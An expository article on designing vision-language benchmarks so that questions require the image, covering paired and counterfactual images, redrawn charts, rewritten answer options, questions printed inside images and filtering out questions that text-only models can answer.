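When general knowledge gives away the answer to a question, such as which wheat treatment gave the lowest yield, a benchmark designer can keep the question and add a second chart with a different answer. In the second chart, mineral fertiliser might give 2.6 tonnes per hectare instead of 4.2, as could happen in a drought. Mineral fertiliser would then have the lowest yield, and the caption's statement that compost did best would still be true.

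If the same question is asked about two charts with different answers, a model without the images gets the same text both times, so any fixed answer is wrong for at least one chart. With $n$ images that all have different answers, a fixed answer is right for at most one of them. This limit holds whether the answer comes from general knowledge, the wording, the caption or memory, so the designer doesn't need to know which shortcut a model uses.

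### Paired photographs and invented charts

*Yin and Yang* (2015) applied the idea to yes/no questions about clipart scenes. People altered the scenes to flip the answers, which added more than 15,000 scenes to the dataset.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) used existing photographs because editing them was harder at the time. For each question in the first VQA dataset, the researchers showed a worker 24 similar photographs and asked for one in which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the chosen photograph. The enlarged dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million items.

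They argued that equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not be enough. In the first version, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". A text-only model can exploit such differences, so the answers to each question have to vary.

These are the scores of three neural networks on the two versions, after training on similar amounts of data from the version in question:

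| Network | Original VQA | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Similar design with image features | 54.4% | 49.2% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.4% | 56.1% |

The text-only score fell by more than the scores with images, but it was still high. One reason is that pairing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. Questions about the colour of a banana, for example, were hard to pair because almost every banana in the collection was yellow. The most predictable questions are therefore the hardest to pair. In about 9% of cases, the ten workers' most common answer also matched the original answer.

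VQA-CP ("changing priors"), released in 2018, instead redistributed existing questions between the training and test sets so that the common answers to each type of question differed between the two. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training, a model that has only learned to give that answer will do badly on the test. But a developer who knows about the switch can train a model to avoid answers that were common in training, which takes no visual skill. The new split also does little to stop a language model from answering with general knowledge it acquired elsewhere.

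A chart drawn by a program doesn't have these problems, because its designer can choose any values. The two template-based chart benchmarks, FigureQA and DVQA, use invented data. FigureQA names bars and lines after their colours, and DVQA labels its bars with arbitrary words. Nobody expects the dark blue bar to be the tallest or not, so balancing the answers was enough to keep FigureQA's text-only network at 50% accuracy. However, such charts look little like the ones in scientific papers, where labels mean something and readers have expectations.

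### Scoring items in groups

Pairing is less effective if each item is scored separately. Suppose a yes/no question has opposite answers for two images. A model that ignores the images and always answers "yes" gets 50% of the items right, just as it would on an unpaired benchmark with balanced answers. It scores zero if it must answer correctly for both images to earn a point. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) makes this point about the paired clipart scenes.

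Random guessing does better than a fixed answer under this rule. A model that says "yes" with probability $p$, whatever the image, gets

$$p(1-p)$$

of the pairs right. That is 25% for a fair coin and 16% for a model that says "yes" 80% of the time. With four options and independent random guesses, the chance level for a pair is $1/4 \times 1/4$, or about 6%.

*NaturalBench* (2024) puts two photographs and two questions in each group. The answer to one question might be "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, with the answers to the other question reversed. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs that models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, had mixed up. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and two annotators had to agree on each answer.

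The first three rows below follow from the arithmetic, and the last two are results from the benchmark.

| Who or what answers | Single items | One question, both photographs | One photograph, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" to one question, "no" to the other | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
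| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |

A model that ignores the photographs can still answer both questions correctly for half of them, so scoring each photograph on both questions does not rule out text-only shortcuts. Scoring each question across both photographs does, as does scoring all four items together. GPT-3.5, which received no images, stayed at chance on the four-item score even after training on half of the benchmark's questions and answers.

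Group scores can make a model look worse than it is. If o3 made errors at random on 13.9% of the items, it would get all four items in a group right $0.861^4 = 55\%$ of the time, almost exactly its actual group score. A better sign that a model is ignoring the image is a score on both photographs well below the square of its accuracy. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model from 2023, the square was 45%, but it got both photographs right for only 38% of questions, so it must often have given the same answer to both. For o3, the square was 74%, and it got both right for 73% of questions.

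A model that gives the same answer for both images may still be able to tell them apart. *NaturalBench* used each model's probabilities to make it give different answers for the two photographs. This raised GPT-4o's score on both photographs from 65% to 94%, far above the 50% that guessing would achieve under this rule. GPT-4o's probabilities usually favored "yes" more strongly for the correct photograph, but its preference for one answer often outweighed the difference. A tester should send each image in a separate request, because a model that receives both can use the fact that the answers must differ, which is a considerable advantage.

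### Images that contradict common knowledge

To test expectations as strong as the one that bananas are yellow, researchers have to make the images themselves. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains yes/no questions about charts, tables, maps and other pictures, and about versions of them that people edited. Of its 1,129 questions, 206 are about charts and 155 about tables. One edited map swaps Delaware and Arizona, but GPT-4V still placed Delaware farthest north.

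GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, answered 67.6% of all questions correctly but only 38.4% of those about edited images. For just 31.4% of questions, it was right about every image. Guan and colleagues diagnosed its failures by comparing its answers within each pair. If it was right about the original and gave the same answer for the edited version, they attributed the error to prior knowledge. Although the benchmark was designed to provoke reliance on prior knowledge, they attributed only 22% of failures to prior knowledge or unfounded assumptions, and 46% to misreading the image. The rest were mixed or unclear.

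*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three generated images each. One image matches the answer that the question's wording suggests, and the other two contradict it. For instance, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but the image may show a long-necked elephant or camel. Each question also begins with a misleading fact that points to the expected answer.

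| Who answered | Expected images | Unexpected images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without images | 92.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| People | 99.7% | 98.3% |

GPT-4o's image gain was 66 points on the unexpected images and slightly negative on the expected ones. A benchmark of only expected images would therefore barely test whether GPT-4o could see them. A benchmark should still include expected images, because a developer could raise the score on unexpected ones by training a model to avoid the expected answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored four points higher than GPT-4o on the unexpected images, but the two were practically tied at about 75% across all 900 images.

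*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest scores. Five leading models of that year were shown pictures such as a five-legged puma, an Adidas-style logo with four stripes and a chessboard with an extra row. Their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. One of the seven tasks raised the average because it used yes/no questions, about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, close to chance. On the other six tasks, which involved counting, they averaged about 11%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly.

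Newer models still sometimes give the expected answer when the image contradicts it. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where the expected bird is a parrot. The study kept only cases in which a model preferred the expected answer without the image. When shown the image, the models switched to the correct answer in 64% to 82% of these cases.

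They also ran part of the test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When the picture was cropped to the surprising object, these models kept the answer it supported in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size. Their answers therefore depended on the relevant part of the picture.

### Does this test ordinary reading?

A model that reads ordinary charts well could still miscount the legs in a picture of a five-legged puma. Nearly every puma has four legs, and what looks like a fifth is usually a tail, a shadow or a flaw in the picture. It is reasonable to rely more on prior knowledge when the evidence is unclear, and models seem to do this. In seven of the tests by Vankadaru and DuTell, heavy blurring made models choose the answer shown in the image 20 to 48 points less often, whether their expectation was weak or strong. A low score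 on altered images may therefore reflect unclear alterations as much as a model's tendency to favor its expectations over clear visual evidence.

The images can also be unnatural or hard to judge. *CounterCount* (2026), which tests how models count the parts of familiar objects, notes that a similar benchmark, CDH-Bench, includes ambiguous images. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' questions, so some alterations must be hard even for people to count.

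One reply is to check the other explanations first. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, did so with 302 scenarios, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch. A model has to pass three checks before its answer about the altered image counts:

1. Shown a normal picture, it knows that the statue holds a torch.
2. Shown the altered picture, it recognises the statue.
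3. Given the altered picture and a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword, it accepts the sentence.

The third check identifies models that fail to contradict common sense even when the text requires it. Each check consists of a true and a false statement, and the model must judge both correctly, so it can't pass by always answering "true". With these checks in place, Lee and colleagues still found that every model except GPT-4o relied too heavily on language priors.

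As a simpler control, Vo and colleagues asked the same models about unaltered pictures, and the models scored 100%. This shows that the models recognised the subjects, but not that they could count the parts, because a model that recognises a chessboard can recall that it has eight rows without counting them. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from the altered images, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%, so the familiar surroundings had clearly been misleading the models. But over a quarter of the answers were now neither correct nor the familiar one, which suggests that the models also had difficulty counting.

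Alterations to charts are easier to make plausible. A wheat yield of 2.6 tonnes with mineral fertiliser is surprising but possible, while 60 tonnes would mostly test whether a model accepts nonsense. The alteration also has to be legible at the size the model receives. Some of the models Vankadaru and DuTell tested shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels across, which could make a small change in a bar impossible to see.

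The best control is a chart that has gone through the same redrawing process with its original values. If a model also fails on that chart, the redrawing may be the cause. Including altered charts whose answers match expectations also helps, because a model then can't succeed just by choosing the surprising answer.

### Charts with new data

Models' scores on redrawn charts have improved quickly. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, made new charts and questions in the style of a standard 53-question test of how well people read charts. GPT-4 and Gemini scored below the general public and relied heavily on prior knowledge. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, repeated this with another new set. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%, all better than people overall. The two studies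 used different charts, so their scores are only loosely comparable, but the improvement is far too large for the change in charts to explain all of it.

Neither study shows whether the same model does worse when the values in a chart change. *Chartographer* tests this with 440 questions from three benchmarks: ChartQA, with charts mostly from the web; CharXiv, with charts from scientific papers; and ChartMuseum, which has more varied designs. For each chart, GPT-5.2 recovers the values and writes code that redraws it. People check the difficult cases. Another program then generates ten new sets of values, and code calculates the correct answer for each. As a control, the same drawing code also redraws each chart with its original values.

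| Model | Benchmark | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ChartQA | 92.7% | 94.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | CharXiv | 77.0% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ChartMuseum | 70.4% | 71.8% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChartQA | 92.7% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CharXiv | 66.2% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChartMuseum | 69.0% | 70.4% | 54.1% |

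Redrawing charts with new data changed GPT-5.4's accuracy little on ChartQA and CharXiv, but lowered both models' accuracy by about 15 points on ChartMuseum. Accuracy on charts redrawn with the same data was slightly higher than on the originals, so redrawing alone didn't cause that drop.

The paper puts more weight on how often a model succeeds on the new data after answering the original chart correctly. Across all 15 models, this was 90% on ChartQA, 63% on CharXiv and 51% on ChartMuseum. Because a model may have answered the original correctly by luck, a fairer baseline than 100% is how often it is also right about a redrawn chart with the same data. Calculated from the paper's counts, that was 95%, 83% and 78%, respectively. On ChartMuseum, then, nearly half of the apparent failure to adapt occurs even when the data haven't changed.

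The wrong answers also give only limited evidence of memorisation. When the nine commercial models had answered an original ChartMuseum question correctly, they wrongly repeated that answer on the altered chart in 9% of cases and gave a new wrong answer in 33%. On one chart of activities across a lifetime, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named television as the longest time-waster after the data had changed, and its explanation fitted the original chart better. This looks like memory, but the two charts had similar shapes, so the model may have misread the altered one.

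New values can also make a question harder. In one chart, the peak moved to a month with no label on the axis, so a model had to work out which month it was. The researchers checked 142 ChartMuseum questions by hand and judged 138 to be about as difficult after redrawing, but those charts were redrawn with the original data. Some of the 15-point loss on new data may therefore come from harder charts rather than shortcuts. The models adapted best when the answer relied on text printed in the chart, and less well when they had to compare shapes or positions.

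### What new values can and cannot fix

Redrawing a chart with different values is a strong defence against memorised answers. If a model has memorised 4.2 tonnes for mineral fertiliser, that answer is wrong once the chart shows 3.6. A designer can also generate new values for each release, in case the previous charts have ended up in training data.

The new values have to change the answer, though. *Chartographer* keeps some charts whose new data leave the answer unchanged, so a model that repeats its old answer gets credit for them. To limit what a text-only model can score, a designer should keep only versions with different answers and award a point only when the model gets all of them right.

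A new chart may also contradict the old caption. If mineral fertiliser now gives 5 tonnes, the caption's claim that compost did best is false, and the question tests whether the model follows the chart or the caption, as in the study that planted false captions. Updating the caption to name mineral fertiliser would give away the answer again. It is safer to remove the claim from the caption, or to change only values that the text doesn't mention.

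Generated values can have patterns of their own. If a program always picks yields between 2 and 6 tonnes, a model trained on its charts will learn to guess around 4. Training a text-only model on the generated questions is therefore still a useful check. If the new values are printed on the bars, a model can answer by reading the numbers, without judging the heights of the bars.

Some figures can't be redrawn. *Chartographer* left out 14 of its 335 source charts, mostly because they were too dense or had unusual layouts, such as diagrams of energy flows with many crossing paths. The method works only for figures that a program can draw from a table of values, which rules out microscope images, medical scans and photographs of equipment.

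## Changing the answer format and moving text into the image

A designer can't redraw a microscope image or a medical scan with new values, but can change the text around it. Rewriting the answer options removes clues to the right answer, and moving facts or the whole question into the image leaves a model less text to work from. Both usually lower text-only scores, but this doesn't guarantee that a question tests how well a model reads a figure.

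### Clues in the answer options

The options for a question about the wheat chart could give away the answer in at least four ways.

| Clue | Question | Correct option | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible alternatives | What was the yield with compost? | 4.5 tonnes per hectare | 0.002, 300 or 8,000 tonnes per hectare |
| Length | How did mineral fertiliser affect the yield? | It raised the yield, though by slightly less than compost did | No effect; lowered it; doubled it |
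| Specificity | How far apart were compost and no fertiliser? | 1.5 tonnes per hectare | Slightly; moderately; very far |
| Wording | Which treatments gave more than 4 tonnes per hectare? | Compost and mineral fertiliser | Compost; mineral fertiliser; no fertiliser |

In the last row, the plural "treatments" fits only one option. Yuan and colleagues give two main reasons why models can answer benchmark questions from the text, and one is that the wording and options leave only one plausible answer.

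Writers often leave these clues by accident, because making an option correct may take a qualification or an exact number that a wrong option doesn't need.

### Rewriting the options in MicroVQA

*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such clues matter. Twelve biologists wrote 1,042 questions about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, and gave long answers in their own words. The researchers first turned these into multiple-choice questions in the usual way, by asking a language model for five wrong options. The correct option was about twice as long as the wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 85.1% on these questions with the images and 82.7% without them, though the paper's main text gives the score without images as 93%. GPT-4o rarely answered well when given some of the original questions without options, so the options must have helped it a great deal.

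They rewrote the questions in two stages. First, a physician trained in writing medical board exams converted 50 questions by hand, and the team used these to tune a prompt that converted the rest. The wrong options were now 87% as long as the correct one, but models still scored 76% to 82% with the images. The second stage, called RefineBot, used GPT-4o in several roles:

1. It answers the question without the image.
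2. If the answer is right, it explains which clues it used.
3. It rewrites the question and the wrong options to remove those clues.
4. It checks that the question and the correct answer still mean the same thing.
5. It starts again with the new version, for up to five rounds, until it answers wrongly.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also both had to answer the final version incorrectly twice. If repeated attempts to produce such a version failed, the version from the first stage stayed in the benchmark. The biologist who wrote each question then checked it.

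One question asked what had caused "eye-ball" shaped features in an electron microscope image of a neuron. GPT-4o correctly chose ice contamination without seeing the image, partly because ice can form round shapes. The new version called the features "spherical" and offered two alternatives that can also look round, air bubbles and clumps of protein.

These are the scores for the two models that the researchers tested with and without images on both the first and the final version:

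| Model | First version, with images | First version, without | Final version, with images | Final version, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.4% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5% | 82.4% | 51.1% | 47.2% |

The rewriting lowered the text-only scores by 35 to 42 points and the scores with images by about as much. Claude's image gain rose from 3 points to about 6, and Gemini's fell from 6 to about 4. For these models, the questions became much harder but barely more dependent on the image.

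One possible reason is that the questions still didn't need their images. Another is that the models of 2024 read microscope images too poorly to benefit from them. Burgess and colleagues favour the second explanation, because half of the 30 wrong answers that experts reviewed came mainly from misreading the image.

Results from newer models support them. In the Mirage experiments, Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points higher with the images than the best 2024 model, OpenAI's o1, which scored 52.8%. Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro scored well below o1's 49.2%, although the prompts differed. The improvement therefore seems to come from the images. However, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about twice the chance level without images.

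The options still contain clues. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received only the options, without the question or the image, it scored 44.0%, two points less than with the question. The gap was larger for o1, which scored 37.7% without the question and 49.2% with it. Rewriting questions until a particular model fails also makes rankings slightly unfair to that model. GPT-4o lost 41% of its score in the second stage, while o1 lost 35%.

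### Removing the question and keeping the image

A model can also use the options to guess the answer when it sees the image but not the question. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, tested for this while building PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language. While writing the multiple-choice questions, they gave 11 models each image and its options without the question. If the models chose correctly more than about 60% of the time, annotators reviewed the question. They could make the wrong options more plausible, add more options or "none of the above", or make the question open-ended.

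They then repeated the test on the finished benchmark.

| Model | Input | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Everything | 65.9% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No question | 56.0% | 51.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No image | 29.1% | 54.2% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Everything | 62.5% | 78.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | No question | 47.7% | 51.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | No image | 24.0% | 52.2% | 7.6% |

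The researchers rotated the options in each multiple-choice question and gave credit only if the model chose correctly in every order. A model that guesses at random each time succeeds on 0.4% of the questions. A model that guesses once and picks the same option wherever it appears succeeds on about a quarter, because the questions have about four options on average. GPT-5.4 scored 24% without the image, which is close to that rate. It scored 48% without the question, so the image and options together must often be enough to identify the answer.

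Kołos and colleagues suggest that this happens because some options match the image better than others. The same can happen with a chart. Suppose a question asks for the wheat yield with mineral fertiliser and offers 3.6, 4.2, 5.1 and 5.8 tonnes. Only 4.2 matches a bar, so a model can choose it without using the treatment named in the question. A blind test would not reveal this flaw, because the model still needs the chart. If the wrong options include 3.0 and 4.5, the heights of the other two bars, the model has to identify the bar for mineral fertiliser.

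### Open answers and how to grade them

Open questions have no options that could give away the answer. When Kołos and colleagues removed the images, six models scored between 1% and 12% on open questions and around 50% on yes/no questions. This is a good reason to use open questions, as LABBench2 does, but the answers need a reliable grader.

PoVisLE compares each answer with a list of accepted ones. The question specifies the form of the answer, and people checked models' answers for valid variants missing from the list. The rules also require correct spelling. A model that names the Warsaw Uprising but capitalises it as "Powstanie Warszawskie" gets no credit, because standard Polish uses lower case. This strictness suits a test of Polish, but in a chart benchmark it would penalise models that had read the chart correctly. An overly strict grader also lowers the text-only score, which makes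 the questions seem more dependent on their images than they are.

The alternative is to have a second model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Kołos and colleagues decided against this because the judge might share the cultural biases they wanted to measure. Those biases matter less for charts, where the judge mostly has to recognise that "4.2 t/ha" means 4.2 tonnes per hectare, but the judge still needs a rule for answers that are nearly right.

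A simple rule accepts any answer within 5% of the correct value. For the yield with mineral fertiliser, that allows an error of 0.21 tonnes, which is reasonable. For the difference of 0.3 tonnes between compost and mineral fertiliser, it allows an error of only 0.015 tonnes, and nobody could read the axis that precisely. For an answer that is a year, such as 2020, it allows an error of 101 years.

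A margin based on a careful reader's error works better, but that error grows when a question combines several readings. If readers can read each bar to within 0.1 tonnes, the difference between two bars can be off by 0.2. The grader would then have to accept anything from 0.1 to 0.5 as the difference between compost and mineral fertiliser, which makes the question too easy to guess. The writer should choose bars whose values differ more. On a logarithmic axis, a percentage margin does work because equal distances represent equal ratios.

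### MMMU-Pro's three changes

Adding more answer options also makes guessing harder, without the need to grade open answers. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *MMMU-Pro* as the second of three changes to the college-level benchmark MMMU.

The first was a filter in which four open language models answered each question ten times without its image. A model counted as able to answer a question if more than five of its ten answers were right, and the researchers removed any question that at least three of the four models could answer. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions.

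Next, experts raised the number of options from four to ten, using suggestions that GPT-4o wrote and Claude 3.5 filtered. They also dropped 70 questions with no clear link to their images, leaving 1,730. Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen with its picture and options and took a screenshot or photo of the whole display. In this version, the model receives the question only as part of an image.

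| Who answered | Original MMMU | After filtering, four options | Ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |

Filtering lowered these four models' scores by four or five points, and the extra options lowered them by another nine to 14. Part of the second drop occurred because random guesses are right less often when there are more options. If GPT-4o knew the answers to 53% of the questions and guessed the rest at random, it would score 64.7% with four options and 59.0% with ten. That difference accounts for about half of its 10.7-point loss. The rest probably comes from wrong options that were harder to rule out. More options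 can also add new clues, as they seem to have done in MMLU-Pro.

The last change had very different effects on different models. GPT-4o lost four points, while VILA-1.5-40B fell almost to chance.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scored 81.0% in the Mirage experiments, apparently with four options, compared with GPT-4o's 64.7%. Today's best models probably score higher. Yue and colleagues estimated that human experts would score between 75.4% and 88.6% with four options, based on people's answers to the original MMMU. The filter has become less effective, because some newer models can answer nearly half of the remaining questions without the images.

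### Does a printed question test more than text recognition?

Printing a question inside the image makes the image necessary even for a question that involves no figure, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" A model can't see the question without the screenshot, so its text-only score is at chance. Once it has the screenshot, it only has to read the words and remember that the answer is Lincoln, so the image gain would be large.

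Yue and colleagues reply that it is worth testing whether models can handle screenshots, because people often send them to AI systems. That is true, but testing whether models can read a figure is a different aim. To measure how much a question printed in a screenshot depends on its figure, a tester should erase the figure and leave the words.

Another approach is to move only some of the facts. MathVerse, a 2024 benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, gives each problem in several versions. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes five, which are easiest to see in an invented problem about a triangle with two equal sides:

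| Version | Text that comes with the diagram |
|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Triangle ABC has its apex at A. AB = AC, and angle A is 40°. What is angle B? |
| Text-lite | AB = AC, and angle A is 40°. What is angle B? |
| Vision-intensive | Angle A is 40°. What is angle B? |
| Vision-dominant | AB = AC. What is angle B? |
| Vision-only | None, because the question is inside the diagram |

In the first two versions, a model can work out the answer of 70° without the diagram. In the vision-dominant version, only the diagram gives the 40° angle. This version is the most useful for testing figure reading because the question is still ordinary text. In the vision-only version, the model also has to read the printed question, so a further drop in score could come from that extra task.

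A score averaged over the five versions mixes problems that need their diagrams with problems that don't, so a MathVerse result is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* uses the text-dominant version for its main experiments.

### The same puzzle as text and as an image

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, put *all* the information in both the image and the text. Their benchmark, CrossMath, has 250 puzzles made of arithmetic equations that cross each other like the words in a crossword, and a model has to fill in the missing numbers. The model receives the puzzle as an image, as a text table or as both, and people checked that the two forms contained the same information.

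Qwen3.5-Plus completely solved 92.8% of the puzzles when given only the text, 12.4% when given only the image and 74.8% when given both. The text contained enough information to solve every puzzle, but adding the image made the model worse at solving them.

CrossMath measures how much a model's performance depends on whether it gets the evidence as text or as an image. It doesn't measure visual dependence, because the text version makes the image unnecessary. The format matters far more here than for the ordinary tables in TABVERSE, where Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with text and pictures. A likely reason is that the answer to one equation feeds into the next, so a single mistake can spoil the whole puzzle. From the image, Qwen3.5-Plus got 35.7% of the individual numbers right, nearly three times the share of puzzles it solved completely.

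Xu and colleagues argue that misreading is not the main cause. They give three reasons: models made few errors when they copied the images into tables, training on the puzzles helped, and accuracy fell as the number of steps increased. The first is the most convincing. The second is weaker, because training with images could also improve reading. The third doesn't rule out misreading either, because a model that reads correctly 80% of the time at each step will get through four steps without a misreading only 41% of the time.

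After training on images of 5,000 other puzzles, the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.4% of the puzzles from images, up from 3.2%. It also improved on the text version, from 44.0% to 76.4%, so it had learned to solve this kind of puzzle as well as to handle the images. The gap between text and images narrowed from 41 points to 26.

### Text as characters and text as pixels

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well seven models answered typed questions and pictures of the same questions. If the pictures added only a test of text recognition, a model that could copy the words correctly would do equally well on both. The table below gives results for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions on many academic subjects (MMLU). In the last column, the model first copied the text from the picture and then answered from its copy in a separate request.

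| Model | Test | Typed text | Picture of the text | Copied out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU | 92.3% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | 78.4% | 71.0% | 73.6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on the mathematics problems when they were shown as pictures. It recovered the full loss when it copied out the text and worked from its copy, so it could read the problems well enough to solve them. Sun and colleagues found that most models wrote far shorter answers to pictures and often skipped the working. Training models on their own worked solutions, paired with the pictures, closed the gap. Copying isn't a neutral test of reading, though, because it can lower performance, as it did sharply for GPT-5.2.

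The prompt also seems to matter. *Same Content, Different Answers* told models to think step by step whether they received text or pictures. On similar mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.4% with text and 82.1% with pictures, but only 19.5% and 24.8% in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Some gaps between text and pictures remained even on questions that the models could copy perfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1% with text and 85.1% with pictures on MMLU.

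Other work also suggests that reading errors aren't the whole explanation. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that showing text as an image lowered Ovis2.5-9B's score by 1 point on perception questions but by 9.4 on reasoning questions. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), 92% of the wrong answers to pictures of mathematics problems came after a model had extracted the text correctly. But the models would have got some of these problems wrong as typed text too, so the 92% doesn't measure how much of the gap between typed and pictured text is unrelated to reading.

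The size of the gap varies even among capable models. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score on mathematics problems fell from 79.9% to 73.9%, while two small Qwen3-VL models lost only 1 to 2 points on a subset of the problems. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could also change accuracy by up to 38 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. A benchmark that prints its questions in unusual styles may therefore penalise a model for reasons unrelated to the figures.

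Moving text into images can lower scores more when the text is long. *ReadBench* (Clavié and Brand, 2025) converted text into page images and tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The average loss was between 2% and 7% for texts of up to one page, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 30% on texts of two to three pages. With pages from real papers, models can score higher on images than on text. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with page images and 51.9% with text on questions about the prose of scientific papers. They suggest that the models had seen many similar pages in training. The images also showed only the relevant pages, which would have made the answers easier to find if the text version contained the whole paper.

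## Removing questions that text-only models can answer

Rewriting answer options and redrawing charts take work on every question. A designer who already has thousands of questions can instead run models on them without the images and delete the ones that the models answer correctly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the models. Stronger models find more shortcuts, and using models from several companies keeps one model's habits from deciding what goes.
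2. Give each model the text it would get in the real test, including any caption, but not the image.
3. Collect one or more answers from each model.
4. Delete every question for which enough of the answers are right.
5. Have a person review the questions that remain.

Published filters differ most in the fourth step. Some delete a question after a single correct answer, while others require a majority of 40.

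### MMStar's eight language models

MMStar, the 2024 benchmark introduced in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, began as 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks. The researchers gave the questions without their images to eight language models: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and six open models with at least 20 billion parameters.

The models did surprisingly well for their time. Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU. In ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, 57.2% of the questions had correct answers from at least six of the eight models. In AI2D, 46.2% did. Random guessing among four options would give six or more correct answers on only 0.4% of questions, so luck explains almost none of these two results.

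The researchers used a stricter rule for deleting questions, dropping any that three or more of the models got right, which left 11,607. Three experts then picked the final 1,500 by hand, checking that each answer depended on the image. They also balanced the set by difficulty and subject, with 250 questions in each of six areas, so they didn't necessarily find fault with the 10,107 they left out.

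Without images, the best of the 16 vision-language models in the study scored 27.3% on the finished benchmark, against a chance level of 24.6%. The text-only filter didn't use these models, so their scores are better evidence than the language models' scores that the questions need their images. The researchers take the language models' near-chance scores as proof, but the eight models that did the filtering were bound to score low. At most two of the eight had been right on any remaining question, so their average, which was 19%, couldn't exceed 25% unless they changed their answers.

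### MMGist's 40 answers per question

Yuan and colleagues applied a more lenient rule to 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen3.6-35B) each answered every question eight times from its text alone, giving 40 answers per question. The researchers deleted a question if more than half of its answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions.

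This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%.

The researchers then had twelve models answer the remaining questions with the images, and dropped the 4,954 questions on which average accuracy was above 90%. Next, they looked for faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key. Simple rules flagged 5,477 questions, five models voted on each, and people confirmed that 1,569 were faulty and removed them. The remaining 7,262 questions make up a benchmark called MMGist.

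Together, the three filters kept 15.7% of MMMU's questions and 96.0% of those in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. The MMMU figure therefore doesn't mean that models could answer the other 84% from the text. MMGist still contains some shortcuts. For example, a four-option question that the inspectors answered correctly 45% of the time would stay, though random guessing gives 25%.

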